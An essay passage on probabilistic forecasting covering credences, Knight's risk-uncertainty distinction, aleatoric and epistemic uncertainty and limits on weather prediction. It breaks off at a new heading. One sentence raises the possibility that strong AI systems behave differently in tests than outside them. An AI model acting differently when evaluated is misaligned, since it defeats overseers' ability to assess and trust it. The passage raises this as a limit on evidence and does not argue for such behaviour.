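# Irreducible uncertainty and the limits of probabilistic forecasting: when a credence is a guess and when it carries information

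## Credences, chances and Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty

Probabilistic forecasting means stating how likely an event is as a number between 0 and 1, or as a percentage. Weather services, insurers and bookmakers do it every day and can check their numbers against thousands of past cases. People also put such numbers on events that have never happened, such as the arrival of AI that transforms society or a catastrophe caused by AI. Scholars disagree about whether these numbers carry information or only make a guess look precise. Part of the dispute concerns irreducible uncertainty, which is uncertainty that remains no matter what evidence of a stated kind anyone gathers before the event.

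Probabilities that look alike can rest on different grounds. For example, someone might say that a fair die will show six with probability 1/6, that a large asteroid will strike the Earth this century with some tiny probability, and that AI will cause a catastrophe with probability 10% (the figure is only an example). The die's probability rests on symmetry, since it has six faces and nothing in the die or the throw favours any of them. The asteroid's rests mostly on counting, since astronomers can estimate how often large bodies have struck in the past and assume that the rate still holds. The AI catastrophe has no such symmetry and no earlier cases to count, so the 10% comes from someone's weighing of arguments.

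### Frequency, chance and credence

The word "probability" has several meanings, one of which is long-run frequency, the share of trials in which an event occurs. The physicist Andrew Fowlie (2026), in *It's all in your head*, writes it as the limit of k/n as n goes to infinity, where k is the number of occurrences in n trials. This definition works well for dice and fire insurance but badly for anything that happens only once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* points out that a coin tossed once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, however fair it is. A coin that is never tossed has no frequency at all. Richard von Mises, a leading defender of the frequency view, accepted this limitation and held that the probability of one particular person's death has no meaning.

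Even where there are past cases to count, someone has to choose which ones to use. The set chosen to calculate a frequency is called its reference class. A man who wants to know his probability of living to 80 belongs to the class of males, the class of non-smokers and the class of philosophy professors with two vowels in their surnames, and the share who reach 80 presumably differs from class to class. He can't determine from the frequencies alone which of them to use as his own probability.

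From here on, "chance" means a probability that belongs to a physical process itself, whatever anyone believes about it. Some writers, including Fowlie, use the word for long-run frequency instead. The philosopher Charles Peirce compared a die's tendency to land a certain way to a man's habit. On this view, a single throw can have a chance of 1/6 even if the die is never thrown again.

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability between 0 and 1. Two people can hold different credences about the same throw, for instance because one of them has already seen how the die landed. According to the philosopher David Lewis's Principal Principle, a person who knows that the chance of an event is x, and has no other information about the outcome, should have credence x. So 1/6 can be both the chance of a six and the right credence in it. An AI catastrophe may also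 have a chance, but nobody knows it, so the 10% can only be a credence.

Three people did most to build a theory of probability on credences. In 1926 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey treated belief as a basis for action and showed how to derive its strength from a person's preferences among gambles. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined a person's probability for an event as the rate at which the person would trade a sure payment for one that depends on the event, and denied that any other kind of probability exists. In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage proved that if a person's preferences obey certain axioms, a single probability function and a scale of values together represent them.

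For this school, a probability means the same thing whether the uncertainty is aleatoric (from randomness in the process) or epistemic (from lack of knowledge). As Fowlie puts the view, the person is uncertain either way, and the number describes that person's state.

### How evidence moves a credence

Bayes' rule tells a person how to revise a credence when evidence arrives. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation:

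posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior is the credence before the evidence and the posterior is the credence after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true.

Suppose a player thinks a die is either fair or loaded to show six half the time. Her prior for "loaded" is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. She throws a six. The probability of a six is 1/2 if the die is loaded and 1/6 if it is fair, so the likelihood ratio is 3, her odds rise to 3 to 9, and her posterior is 25%. A second six brings her to even odds, or 50%. A friend who watches the same two throws but starts at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, ends at 9 to 99, a little over 8%.

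Both have applied the rule correctly, but they still disagree by a factor of six because the rule does not specify a starting point.

### The Dutch book argument

The best-known argument that credences should obey the laws of probability is about bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of a person with credence 0.51 in a statement and 0.51 in its negation. If credences are betting prices, she will pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the statement is true, and another 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is false. She spends $1.02 and gets back $1, because exactly one ticket will pay, so she loses two cents whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is a Dutch book.

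A general theorem states that anyone whose betting prices break the probability axioms can be offered a set of bets that guarantees them a loss. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved a converse, that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss if the prices obey the axioms. De Finetti called credences coherent if they do not expose their holder to a guaranteed loss.

The argument has well-known gaps, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out at length. A person with incoherent credences can refuse to bet. She may never meet a bookmaker clever enough to exploit her, and one who took the wrong side of the bets would give her a sure gain. Defenders mostly answer that the bets matter because they expose a kind of inconsistency, not because she would lose money. Ramsey objected that such a person's choices would depend on the form in which someone offered her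 the options.

Even if the Dutch book argument succeeds completely, it requires only that a person's credences be coherent. Someone who has read nothing about AI can assign 10% to catastrophe and 90% to no catastrophe, and no bookmaker can use those credences to guarantee them a loss. The same is true of 0.1% and 99.9%. Coherence is a relation among one person's own credences, so a person can be perfectly coherent while knowing nothing about the subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone can obey the axioms and update correctly while being certain that a particular English sentence rules the universe. Such a person lacks an external standard for credences that would play the role truth plays for ordinary beliefs.

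### Knight's objection

Five years before Ramsey wrote, the American economist Frank Knight tried to explain why profit exists under competition (*Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, 1921). Hazard by itself doesn't explain it. In any producer's cellar, a nearly constant proportion of champagne bottles burst, so the producer books the loss as a cost and passes it on to customers. Fire insurance likewise turns fire losses into a predictable cost by pooling many owners. If every hazard were like this, Knight argued, hazards would add to costs and leave no profit.

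Knight asked how people arrive at probabilities. With a perfect die, they can calculate the probability without throwing it. They can't calculate the probability that a building will burn, but they can estimate it from records of the proportion that have burned. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his works can do some calculation, but in the end he makes an estimate, and his situation is so nearly unique that he doesn't have enough similar cases to judge how likely the estimate is to be wrong. Knight used "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group, by calculation or from records, and "uncertainty" for cases like the manufacturer's, which economists now call Knightian uncertainty.

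Knight thought that the manufacturer forms an estimate and feels some degree of confidence in it, which he may well express as a fraction, though readers often take Knight to have claimed that people in this position have no probabilities. He objected that this fraction has the form of a probability judgment without the backing, and that treating it as an objective probability of being right is "fatally misleading". He conceded that the distinction between risk and uncertainty does not affect conduct in a single decision taken in isolation. In one of his examples, an urn contains red and black balls. A man who knows only that both colours are present has to bet as if the chances were equal, while a man who knows that there are three red balls for each black one bets on a 75% chance of red. Both have a definite number to act on, but only the second knows the proportions. Daniel Ellsberg later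 built a puzzle about choice on a similar contrast.

Knight also allowed that the boundary between risk and uncertainty is gradual, since no two buildings are quite alike and every business decision resembles some others. One could look up what share of factory extensions succeed, but he doubted that any manufacturer would stake money on the answer.

In *The General Theory of Employment*, John Maynard Keynes (1937) used examples to explain what he meant by uncertainty. He wrote that roulette is not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy is only slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately uncertain. His examples of real uncertainty were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years ahead, the obsolescence of a new invention, and the position of private wealth-owners in 1970. He wrote that "we simply do not know" about these matters, and that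 there is no scientific basis for calculating any probability for them.

People have to act anyway. According to Keynes, they do so by assuming that the present is a better guide to the future than experience warrants, trusting that current prices reflect the prospects correctly, and copying one another. The resulting opinions can look settled for years, but Keynes thought they were liable to sudden and violent change because so little supports them.

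### The subjectivist answer

Followers of Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage have a reply that applies to copper prices as well as to dice: offer the person a choice. Ramsey's method works roughly like this. Find three outcomes that the person values at 100, 10 and 0. Offer either the middle outcome for certain, or a gamble that yields the best one if a European war breaks out and the worst one if it doesn't. If she is indifferent between the two, her credence in war is

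(10 − 0) / (100 − 0) = 0.1

Her choices imply a number even if she has never thought of one, and the same procedure would produce one for any event. In the 1960s the Chicago economist Milton Friedman wrote that he did not believe Knight's distinction was valid, since economists may treat people as if they had numerical probabilities for everything.

The British economist John Kay, in *radical uncertainty*, quotes that passage and rejects it. He replies that rational people do not bet on most things, and that the sensible response to many questions is "I don't know". A stranger who offers a bet probably knows more than the person he offers it to. Kay's example is the coronavirus pandemic. He and Mervyn King had written in a book published in March 2020 that the world must expect an epidemic from a virus that did not yet exist, but he thinks it senseless to ask how probable an outbreak in Wuhan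 in December 2019 was.

Kay is right that people can decline to bet, and this seriously weakens the claim that everyone already has a precise credence about everything. De Finetti's definition assumes that the person is *obliged* to name a rate. Without that obligation, there may be no single price at which she would both buy and sell the bet. Ramsey observed that in a sense every decision is a bet, but ordinary decisions reveal less about credences than his gambles do. Suppose a town can spend $1 million on a wall that would certainly prevent a flood costing $20 million, and only the money matters. Building the wall shows only that the council's credence in the flood is at least 5%, and not building it shows only that the credence is at most 5%.

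Kay also argues, less convincingly, that it is meaningless to say Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania with probability 0.7, because it either is the capital or it isn't. That objection would be fair if the number were a chance, but as a credence it describes what the speaker knows. Fowlie uses the capital of Liberia as an ordinary example of something a person can be more or less uncertain about.

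The economists Stephen LeRoy and Larry Singell argued in 1987 that Knight, too, assumed people act as if they had subjective probabilities. Kay regards this as rewriting history. Knight's text supports LeRoy and Singell on this narrow point, since his manufacturer assigns a probability and acts on it. But that isn't enough to support Friedman's position, because if Knight never denied that such numbers exist, showing how to extract them doesn't answer him. A person under enough pressure will name a probability for the price of copper in twenty years, but this doesn't weaken Keynes's objection that no calculation lies behind it.

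In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that Knight's uncertainty concerns events that people can list but cannot assign probabilities to, whereas with the most advanced AI systems nobody can list all the possible harmful events. They propose that teams write detailed scenarios of catastrophe and that insurance underwriters then estimate probabilities and losses for each. A forecaster can partly avoid the listing problem by defining the event by its result, such as a given number of deaths from any cause involving AI. The question then has a clear meaning, but the forecaster must still allow for routes to that result that no one has imagined.

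Knight left one way to test an estimate. Decisions like the manufacturer's may be too different from one another to tabulate, but the same person makes many judgments over a lifetime, and others can observe how often he is right. Knight thought that businesses constantly rely on such track records when they choose whom to put in charge, though mostly by intuition. Ramsey reached a similar idea by asking what makes a credence reasonable as well as coherent. If a man habitually concludes that a toadstool is unwholesome when he sees that it is yellow, Ramsey answered, the best credence for him to have in that conclusion is generally the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome.

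Both tests compare judgments with outcomes over many cases. There are plenty of yellow toadstools, but there has been no run of AI catastrophes, so neither test can show whether a forecaster's 10% reflects something learned about the world or is only coherent with the forecaster's other credences. What makes a credence informative, beyond coherence?

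## Irreducible uncertainty and uncertainty from missing measurements

Gathering more evidence can make a credence more informative, but how much it helps depends on what the credence is about. Suppose someone weighs a stone on a scale whose readings scatter around the true weight with a typical error of 10 grams. If the errors are independent, the average of n readings has a typical error of 10/√n grams, so 100 readings reduce it to 1 gram and 10,000 readings to 0.1 grams. This is measurement uncertainty, because the stone already has a definite weight and better instruments or more readings would make it possible to estimate it more precisely.

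If the scale reads 5 grams too heavy, the average of repeated readings settles on a weight that is 5 grams too heavy. Physicists call this a systematic uncertainty, and Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, explain that it persists even with infinite data unless someone corrects the assumption behind it. The scale's owner can do this easily by weighing an object of known weight.

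An election twenty years from now is different because some of the candidates may still be at school and the events that will sway the voters have not happened. A forecaster can learn something from today's polls and past elections, but even if she learned everything that anyone can observe today, most of her uncertainty would probably remain. It will go away completely only when officials count the votes. The exact physical state of the world may already determine the winner, but nobody can observe that state in enough detail to predict the result. Observations lose their predictive value faster in some systems than in others, and forecasters have measured this best for the weather.

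### Randomness and ignorance in one coin toss

Aleatoric uncertainty is the part attributed to randomness, and it remains even for someone who knows the process fully. Uncertainty about a stone's weight is epistemic, because it comes only from lack of knowledge. Fowlie traces the words to the Latin *alea*, a dice game, and the Greek *episteme*, knowledge.

Most practical problems contain both irreducible uncertainty and uncertainty from missing measurements. Li's *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* gives the example of wind loads on a building. Engineers estimate the long-term pattern of these loads from historical records. A longer record improves their estimate but does not make the wind less random.

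A coin with an unknown bias shows how to put numbers on the two parts. Say the coin lands heads either 90% of the time or 10% of the time, and a forecaster thinks these equally likely. Her credence in heads on the next toss is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Information theorists measure uncertainty by entropy. For an event with probability p, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

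Entropy is zero when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 bit when p is 1/2. The forecaster's total uncertainty about the toss is therefore 1 bit. If someone told her which bias the coin has, her credence in heads would move to 0.9 or 0.1, leaving her with H(0.9) = H(0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits of uncertainty from the randomness of the toss. The other 0.53 bits come from not knowing the bias.

The general formula, with Y for the outcome and θ for the unknown bias, is

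H(Y) = E[H(Y | θ)] + I(Y; θ)

The term on the left is total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the entropy that would remain if she knew θ, averaged over her credences about θ. The last term, the mutual information, is the average amount by which learning θ would reduce her uncertainty about Y. Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, describe this decomposition as the most common way to define the two kinds of uncertainty in machine learning.

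Tossing the coin reduces her ignorance but not the randomness. If the first toss is heads, her credence in the 90% bias rises from 50% to 90%, and her credence in another head becomes 82%. Her total uncertainty is now 0.68 bits, of which 0.21 bits come from ignorance. A second head cuts the ignorance to 0.03 bits. If the second toss is tails instead, the two results cancel and her total uncertainty returns to 1 bit. If she is right that the coin has one of these two biases, her total uncertainty will approach 0.47 bits as she keeps tossing, but will not fall below it.

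She would also have given a credence of 50% to heads on a coin she knew to be fair, where the whole bit of uncertainty comes from randomness. She would have given 50% again if she knew only that the coin had two heads or two tails, but then all her uncertainty would come from ignorance, and looking at one side would remove it. Someone who hears only her "50%" cannot tell these situations apart.

### How the split depends on the model

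*Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009), a paper on risk in engineering, calls an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory (the same word as aleatoric) if the modeller doesn't foresee one. On this definition, two modellers can put the same uncertainty, such as the coin's 0.47 bits of randomness, in different categories without either making a mistake.

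Someone who models a die only as an object with six faces treats the roll as random. With enough information about the throw, as Haußmann and colleagues note, the roll is deterministic, so better measurement could reduce the randomness for a model that tracked the die's speed, spin and height. Someone who films each coin toss and calculates how the coin will land can likewise reduce the coin's 0.47 bits, which are irreducible for someone who only counts heads and tails. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classification models, notes more generally that people can reduce "aleatoric" uncertainty by measuring additional features.

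Adding measurements can also leave too few past cases to learn from. Consider a surgeon who predicts survival from a patient's age alone. Her hospital has treated thousands of patients of each age, so she knows the survival rate at each age well and attributes the remaining variation to chance. She then adds blood pressure, kidney function and ten other measurements. These explain part of what had looked like chance, but few or no past patients match a new one on every measurement, so she is much less sure of the survival rate for such a person. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) illustrates the same tradeoff with plotted data. A second variable separates the outcomes better, which lowers aleatoric uncertainty, but leaves more of the plot empty, which raises epistemic uncertainty. This is again the problem of choosing a reference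 class, since a narrower class fits the case better but contains fewer cases.

Researchers also disagree about errors that come from using too simple a model. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of a straight line fitted to curved data. Even with infinite data, the best straight line leaves some error. One school counts this error as aleatoric because no straight line can remove it, while another counts it as epistemic because a curve would. The label matters because a person who calls the error random may stop looking for a better model.

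Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen still think the categories are useful in practice, and earthquake specialists have built procedures around them. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty* reviews the method of the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, which wanted analysts to treat the two kinds of uncertainty separately and to show users the epistemic part in full. A dam owner can then see how often damaging earthquakes are likely and how far further study might move that estimate.

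Quantum events are hard to fit into a definition that depends on the modeller. In standard quantum mechanics, whether a radioactive atom decays within the next hour is random by physical law, and Haußmann and colleagues stress that no richer set of models makes it predictable. Some interpretations of the theory are deterministic, but they give a forecaster no way to learn the outcome in advance. The word "aleatoric" therefore covers both uncertainty that a particular model doesn't remove and uncertainty that, if the theory is right, no model could remove. A forecaster who calls a war or an invention irreducibly uncertain nearly always means only that the evidence and models people have can't remove the uncertainty.

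### Several quantities under two names

Even after choosing a model, people use the two words for different things. Bickford Smith and colleagues found that machine-learning researchers had used "aleatoric uncertainty" for at least four quantities:

- the entropy that would remain in a model's predictions after unlimited data
- the entropy of the process that generates the training data
- the entropy of the data on which someone later evaluates the model
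- the average in the entropy formula above, E[H(Y | θ)], which depends on the model's present beliefs

Uncertainty can eventually fall by much more or less than the formula estimates. Suppose a forecaster thinks a coin is equally likely to have any bias from 0% to 100% heads. Her credence in heads is 50% and her total uncertainty is 1 bit. Most of the coins she considers possible favor one side, so the formula gives 0.72 bits of randomness and 0.28 bits of ignorance, and she expects to remove the 0.28 bits by tossing the coin many times. But if the coin is fair, her total uncertainty after thousands of tosses will still be 1 bit, because she will have learned the bias and found more randomness than she had estimated. Bickford Smith and colleagues ran simulations with similarly simple models and found that the formula could be a poor estimate of how far uncertainty would eventually fall. The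 problem went away as the models were given more data.

"Epistemic uncertainty" is also used in more than one way. Some researchers mean how much unlimited data would reduce the uncertainty of a prediction, and others mean uncertainty about the model's internal quantities. The second can be large when the first is zero. For example, a forecaster may not know which of two mints made a coin, but if both mints make coins with the same bias, finding out would not change her forecast.

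Researchers even disagree about whether epistemic uncertainty is high or low in a given case. Kirchhof and colleagues consider a learner who has ruled out everything except that an event is certain or that it is impossible, like someone who knows that the coin has either two heads or two tails. Her epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum under the entropy formula, because the two remaining possibilities imply opposite outcomes. It is close to its minimum under a rival set of axioms from Wimmer and colleagues (2023), because only two possibilities are left.

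The choice of measure also changes the share of the uncertainty attributed to randomness and to ignorance. Variance is the natural measure for a forecaster who cares about squared error. For the coin that lands heads 90% or 10% of the time, the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Randomness accounts for 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 of this, and ignorance of the bias for the other 0.16. Randomness is thus 36% of the total by variance, compared with 47% by entropy.

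Bickford Smith and colleagues would choose between such measures by starting from a decision. A person specifies what she has to decide and how bad each kind of error would be. Her uncertainty is the loss she expects if she makes the best decision she can on her current beliefs. The reducible part is how much new data would lower this expected loss. To calculate it, she has to say how she will gather the data, because different methods can remove different amounts of uncertainty.

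The reducible part is still hard to estimate in this framework, even though the framework is tidier than the pair of words. Nobody has infinite data, and anyone predicting how much they will learn has to rely on the same beliefs that new data might overturn. Estimates of the two parts also tend to be correlated. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Mucsányi and others that estimated both parts with a wide range of machine-learning methods and found rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. At the top of that range, the two estimates rank cases in almost exactly the same order, so the second adds hardly anything to the first.

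### Unlimited data from the wrong place

In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) uses a mathematical construction to show how much the source of the data can matter. Young describes two regions from which data can come, but the construction is easier to picture as two lamps and a hidden switch.

Someone tosses a fair coin to set a switch to on or off. The left lamp flashes with probability 1/2 each minute, regardless of the switch. The right lamp flashes if the switch is on and stays dark if it is off. An observer knows these rules but can see only the left lamp, and she has to say how likely the right lamp is to flash.

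Her credence is 50%, and her uncertainty is 1 bit. All of it is epistemic under the entropy formula, because anyone who knew the position of the switch could predict the right lamp perfectly. She now watches the left lamp for a million minutes. Each flash is equally probable whether the switch is on or off, so every likelihood ratio is 1, their product is 1, and her odds don't change. But if she watches the right lamp for one minute, her uncertainty drops to zero.

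The example is a problem for a popular definition of epistemic uncertainty, which Young quotes from an influential 2017 paper by Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal: "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data". If "data" means more of the same data, the observer's uncertainty isn't epistemic, so it should be aleatoric. But the entropy formula puts the aleatoric part at zero. Young proves that no classification can satisfy both the definition and the formula.

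He solves this by distinguishing three kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even for someone who knew the hidden facts, such as the position of the switch or the bias of the coin. Sample-reducible uncertainty shrinks with more data from the same source, as ignorance of the coin's bias shrinks with more tosses. Mechanism-reducible uncertainty shrinks only with data from a different source, such as the right lamp. Reporting a single figure for epistemic uncertainty leaves it unclear whether more data or different data would reduce it.

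The result doesn't depend on the right lamp being perfectly reliable. If it follows the switch only 90% of the time, the observer has 0.47 bits of randomness and 0.53 bits of ignorance, as with the biased coin. Watching the left lamp still removes none of the ignorance, while repeatedly watching the right lamp removes it quickly. Young also calculates that if only one in a thousand observations comes from the right lamp, at least a quarter of the ignorance remains on average after 780 observations. A small share of relevant observations does help eventually, but the total number needed is inversely proportional to that share.

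New data can also make a previously irreducible uncertainty reducible. Two people each toss a fair coin out of sight, and a friend tells a listener only whether the results match. The report leaves the listener's credence in heads on the second coin at 50%, but she could now learn that coin's result by looking at the first coin, which would not have helped before the report.

Checking the observer's record would not expose the problem with the lamps. If someone repeated the set-up many times with fresh switches, the right lamp would flash about half the time, as her 50% implies. A second opinion would not help either. Young trained groups of eight small neural networks on the version with the 90% reliable lamp and measured the disagreement within each group, a common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty. During training, the disagreement fell from about 0.33 bits to 0.0005 bits, while the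 true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.53 bits. The networks agreed because they had all learned the same hedged answer. Human forecasters who have studied the same evidence could agree for the same reason.

Young considers the objection that nobody takes the definition literally, and that people only mean that *some* data would reduce the uncertainty. He answers that researchers build the literal definition into their tools. Some systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by automatically collecting more data from the usual source, and at least one widely used method assumes in its formula that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as the dataset grows. This is a fair reply about machine learning, but it has less force against a careful forecaster, who can ask where the useful evidence would come from.

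The lamp example is artificial, but people do extrapolate from one set of conditions to another. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) discusses the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after its rubber O-ring seals failed on a cold morning. The engineering analysis gave too little prominence to how the seals would behave outside the calibrated temperature range. Engineers would have learned little about this from more warm-weather launches, but a lot from tests on cold seals. In one respect they were also worse off than the observer of the lamps, who knows that a hidden switch exists. An analyst who leaves temperature out of a model will not find any uncertainty about it in the model's output.

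Forecasts of an AI catastrophe may run into both difficulties. Only an actual catastrophe would be certain to settle the question, and long experience with AI systems too weak to cause one could reveal little about systems that are strong enough. Controlled tests of stronger systems could provide other evidence, but only if the systems behave in the tests as they would outside them.

### The defence of the two categories

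Sale and colleagues (2026) argue that these problems do not discredit the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) summarises their case. They argue that whether uncertainty is reducible always depends on a stated modelling set-up, which specifies what may change: the amount of data, the variables measured, or the range of models considered. The same uncertainty can therefore be aleatoric in one set-up and epistemic in another without contradiction. In their view, the supposed failures of the distinction are "better understood as flaws of particular mathematical frameworks".

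This deals with most of the examples. The uncertainty about the right lamp is irreducible if the set-up allows only observations of the left lamp, and reducible if it allows one look at the right. The die roll is random for a person who counts faces and predictable for one who measures the throw. Young had anticipated this reply and counts it as a concession, because it makes reducibility depend on the permitted way of gathering data as well as on the uncertainty, which is his own conclusion. The two sides agree on the facts of each example. They disagree about whether two words are enough if people always state the set-up, or whether more words are safer because people usually don't state it.

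Alamri and colleagues take a middle position. They argue that the terms are meaningful once someone has specified the learning situation precisely, but that the literature uses them in too many senses. They add that lower uncertainty is not always an improvement, because a model can grow more confident while moving further from the truth. More data can also make an overconfident model less certain while bringing it closer to the truth.

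Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, likewise observe that whether uncertainty is reducible depends heavily on what one defines as knowledge. A forecaster who calls an uncertainty "irreducible" therefore needs to specify the information available. Whether a drug will pass its trial may be irreducibly uncertain for an investor who reads only public documents, while a statistician who has seen the interim results can already be nearly sure. Both can be right about their own position, but the investor would be wrong to conclude that no one could know.

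### Why an irreducible 50% can be a good forecast

A forecast about something irreducibly uncertain can still carry information. Suppose someone has tossed a coin 10,000 times and seen about 5,000 heads. The coin's bias is a present quantity that she can measure, and her estimate of it is typically off by only half a percentage point, but the next toss is still uncertain by 1 bit. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of research on large AI models, uses a fair coin as its example of aleatoric uncertainty and notes that no further context or data would allow a better prediction than 50%.

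This is Lewis's Principal Principle applied to a known frequency. Fowlie supports it with a theorem of de Finetti's, which applies if a person knows nothing else about the tosses and considers them exchangeable (meaning that the order of heads and tails doesn't affect how probable she finds a sequence). Unless she can measure the throw itself, a person who announces 70% for this coin has made a worse forecast than if she had announced the known frequency.

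The tested coin's 50% also supports forecasts about longer runs. Its owner can say with about 95% confidence that the next 1,000 tosses will give between 469 and 531 heads. The forecaster whose coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time also has a credence of 50% in heads on the next toss. But over 1,000 tosses, she should be almost certain of getting either about 900 heads or about 100.

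## Limits on predicting weather, societies and new knowledge

A person can forecast 1,000 tosses of a tested coin because no toss affects the next. But tomorrow's weather develops out of today's, so a mistake about today's weather carries forward into the forecast for tomorrow.

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz discovered by accident in the early 1960s how fast small errors in starting values can grow. He ran a simple computer simulation of a heated fluid twice, with starting values that differed only in the last decimal place, and the two runs soon diverged. According to RealClimate's *Butterflies, tornadoes and climate modelling* (2008), the model had three equations and no random component, so only the difference in starting values could have separated the runs. Mathematicians call this sensitive dependence on initial conditions, or chaos.

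Suppose the error in a forecast starts at e₀ and doubles every T days, and the forecast is useful until the error reaches some limit L. The forecast then lasts

T × log₂(L / e₀) days

If the error's doubling time T is 2.5 days and the starting error is 1/16 of the limit, the forecast lasts four doublings, or 10 days. Halving the starting error adds only 2.5 days. A 20-day forecast needs a starting error 16 times smaller than the original, and a 30-day forecast needs one 256 times smaller.

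### How far ahead weather forecasts can reach

Estimates of the doubling time of small forecast errors have mostly fallen as models have improved. Lorenz's 28-variable model of 1965 gave about four days, Jule Charney and colleagues settled on five in 1966, and a more detailed model gave three in 1969. Lorenz (1982), in *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model*, used 100 days of real forecasts from the European Centre for Medium Range Weather Forecasts. He compared forecasts for the same day issued at different times and measured how quickly they diverged. Growth slows as errors get large, because two forecasts can't differ much more than two weather maps picked at random. To account for this, he fitted the equation dE/dt = aE − bE², where E is the error, and found that small errors double in about 2.5 days.

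He concluded that ten-day forecasts could become as good as the seven-day forecasts of the time. Forecasters have since achieved roughly that. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, put the useful range at about ten days, up from seven days three decades earlier.

If forecast errors always doubled in the same time, better instruments could in principle extend forecasts without end. *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (Lorenz, 1969) proposed a stricter limit, because errors grow faster in small features of the weather than in large ones. *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026) gives a doubling time of about five days for large-scale patterns and a few minutes for thunderstorms. Errors about individual clouds soon become as large as they can be, then spread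 to the storm systems around them. Lorenz estimated that forecasts could reach about an hour ahead for single cumulus clouds, a few days for ordinary weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns.

Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, illustrates the limit with a series. Suppose forecasts last seven days, and a bigger computer halves the size of the smallest features in the model. Errors in the newly added features grow twice as fast, so the improvement buys only 3.5 days. The next halving buys 1.75 days. The total is

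7 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 14 days

and no finite number of halvings gets past it. Palmer noted in 2024 that nobody knew whether the basic equations of fluid motion strictly have this property.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on the European Centre's model by cutting the uncertainty in the starting conditions to a tenth of its present size. If errors doubled steadily every 2.5 days, this would extend the forecast range by more than eight days. The gain was at most five days, which fits Lorenz's view that small errors grow faster. In one case from the winter of 2015–16, changing the starting conditions by this reduced amount produced a 15-day forecast that differed from the original about as much as the original differed from the actual weather.

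AI weather models have reopened the question of how far ahead weather can be predicted. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, to fit its 2020 forecasts to the weather that followed. The adjustments cut the error at ten days by 86% on average, and some skill lasted to 33 days. They argue that the atmosphere must be at least this predictable at large scales, since some starting state leads to the right weather a month later.

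Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting state required knowing the outcome. The adjustments may also have compensated for GraphCast's faults. Vonich and Hakim reply that they adjusted far fewer numbers than there were weather values to match (about 1.6% as many in the longest runs), and that the adjustments formed a physically sensible pattern. But when they gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, a different AI model, the error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast.

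Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. AI weather models learn from data that leave out the smallest and fastest motions, so they learn the average effect of those motions on large weather systems but not the rapid error growth they cause. When the researchers ran Pangu-Weather in one-hour steps instead of 24-hour steps, small errors grew much faster and the useful range fell from 9.3 days to 2.0, but the one-hour version also has 24 times as many steps in which to accumulate its own mistakes. In a small artificial system, however, networks of identical design showed the rapid growth or lacked it depending only on their training data. A limit measured inside such a model may therefore differ from the atmosphere's. For now, a forecaster can expect about ten days of useful daily forecasts, and most estimates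 put the ceiling at two weeks or somewhat more.

These are averages, and forecasters can often tell when a particular forecast deserves less trust. Palmer explains that they typically run about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states. The atmosphere is in a predictable state if the results stay close together, but not if they scatter. The probability of rain in a weather app is based on the share of runs with rain.

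### Why climate statistics stay predictable

Nobody can say today whether it will rain in Chicago on 10 July next year, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. A small error at the start of a simulation changes which weather arrives on which day, but has almost no effect on how often each kind of weather occurs over many years, because that depends on factors such as sunlight and the composition of the air. RealClimate reports that models extremely sensitive to their starting values still produce stable long-term averages.

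Climate forecasts have limits of their own. Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, thought that the climate might drift between long-lasting states, such as glacial and interglacial periods, without any outside cause. He also distinguished the question of how the climate would differ if carbon dioxide doubled from the question of what the climate will be next century, which people often confuse. A model can be used to estimate the effect of doubling without forecasting the order of events. Predicting next century's climate also requires a forecast of how much carbon dioxide people will emit, which can't be derived from physics.

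### Luck and missing information in social systems

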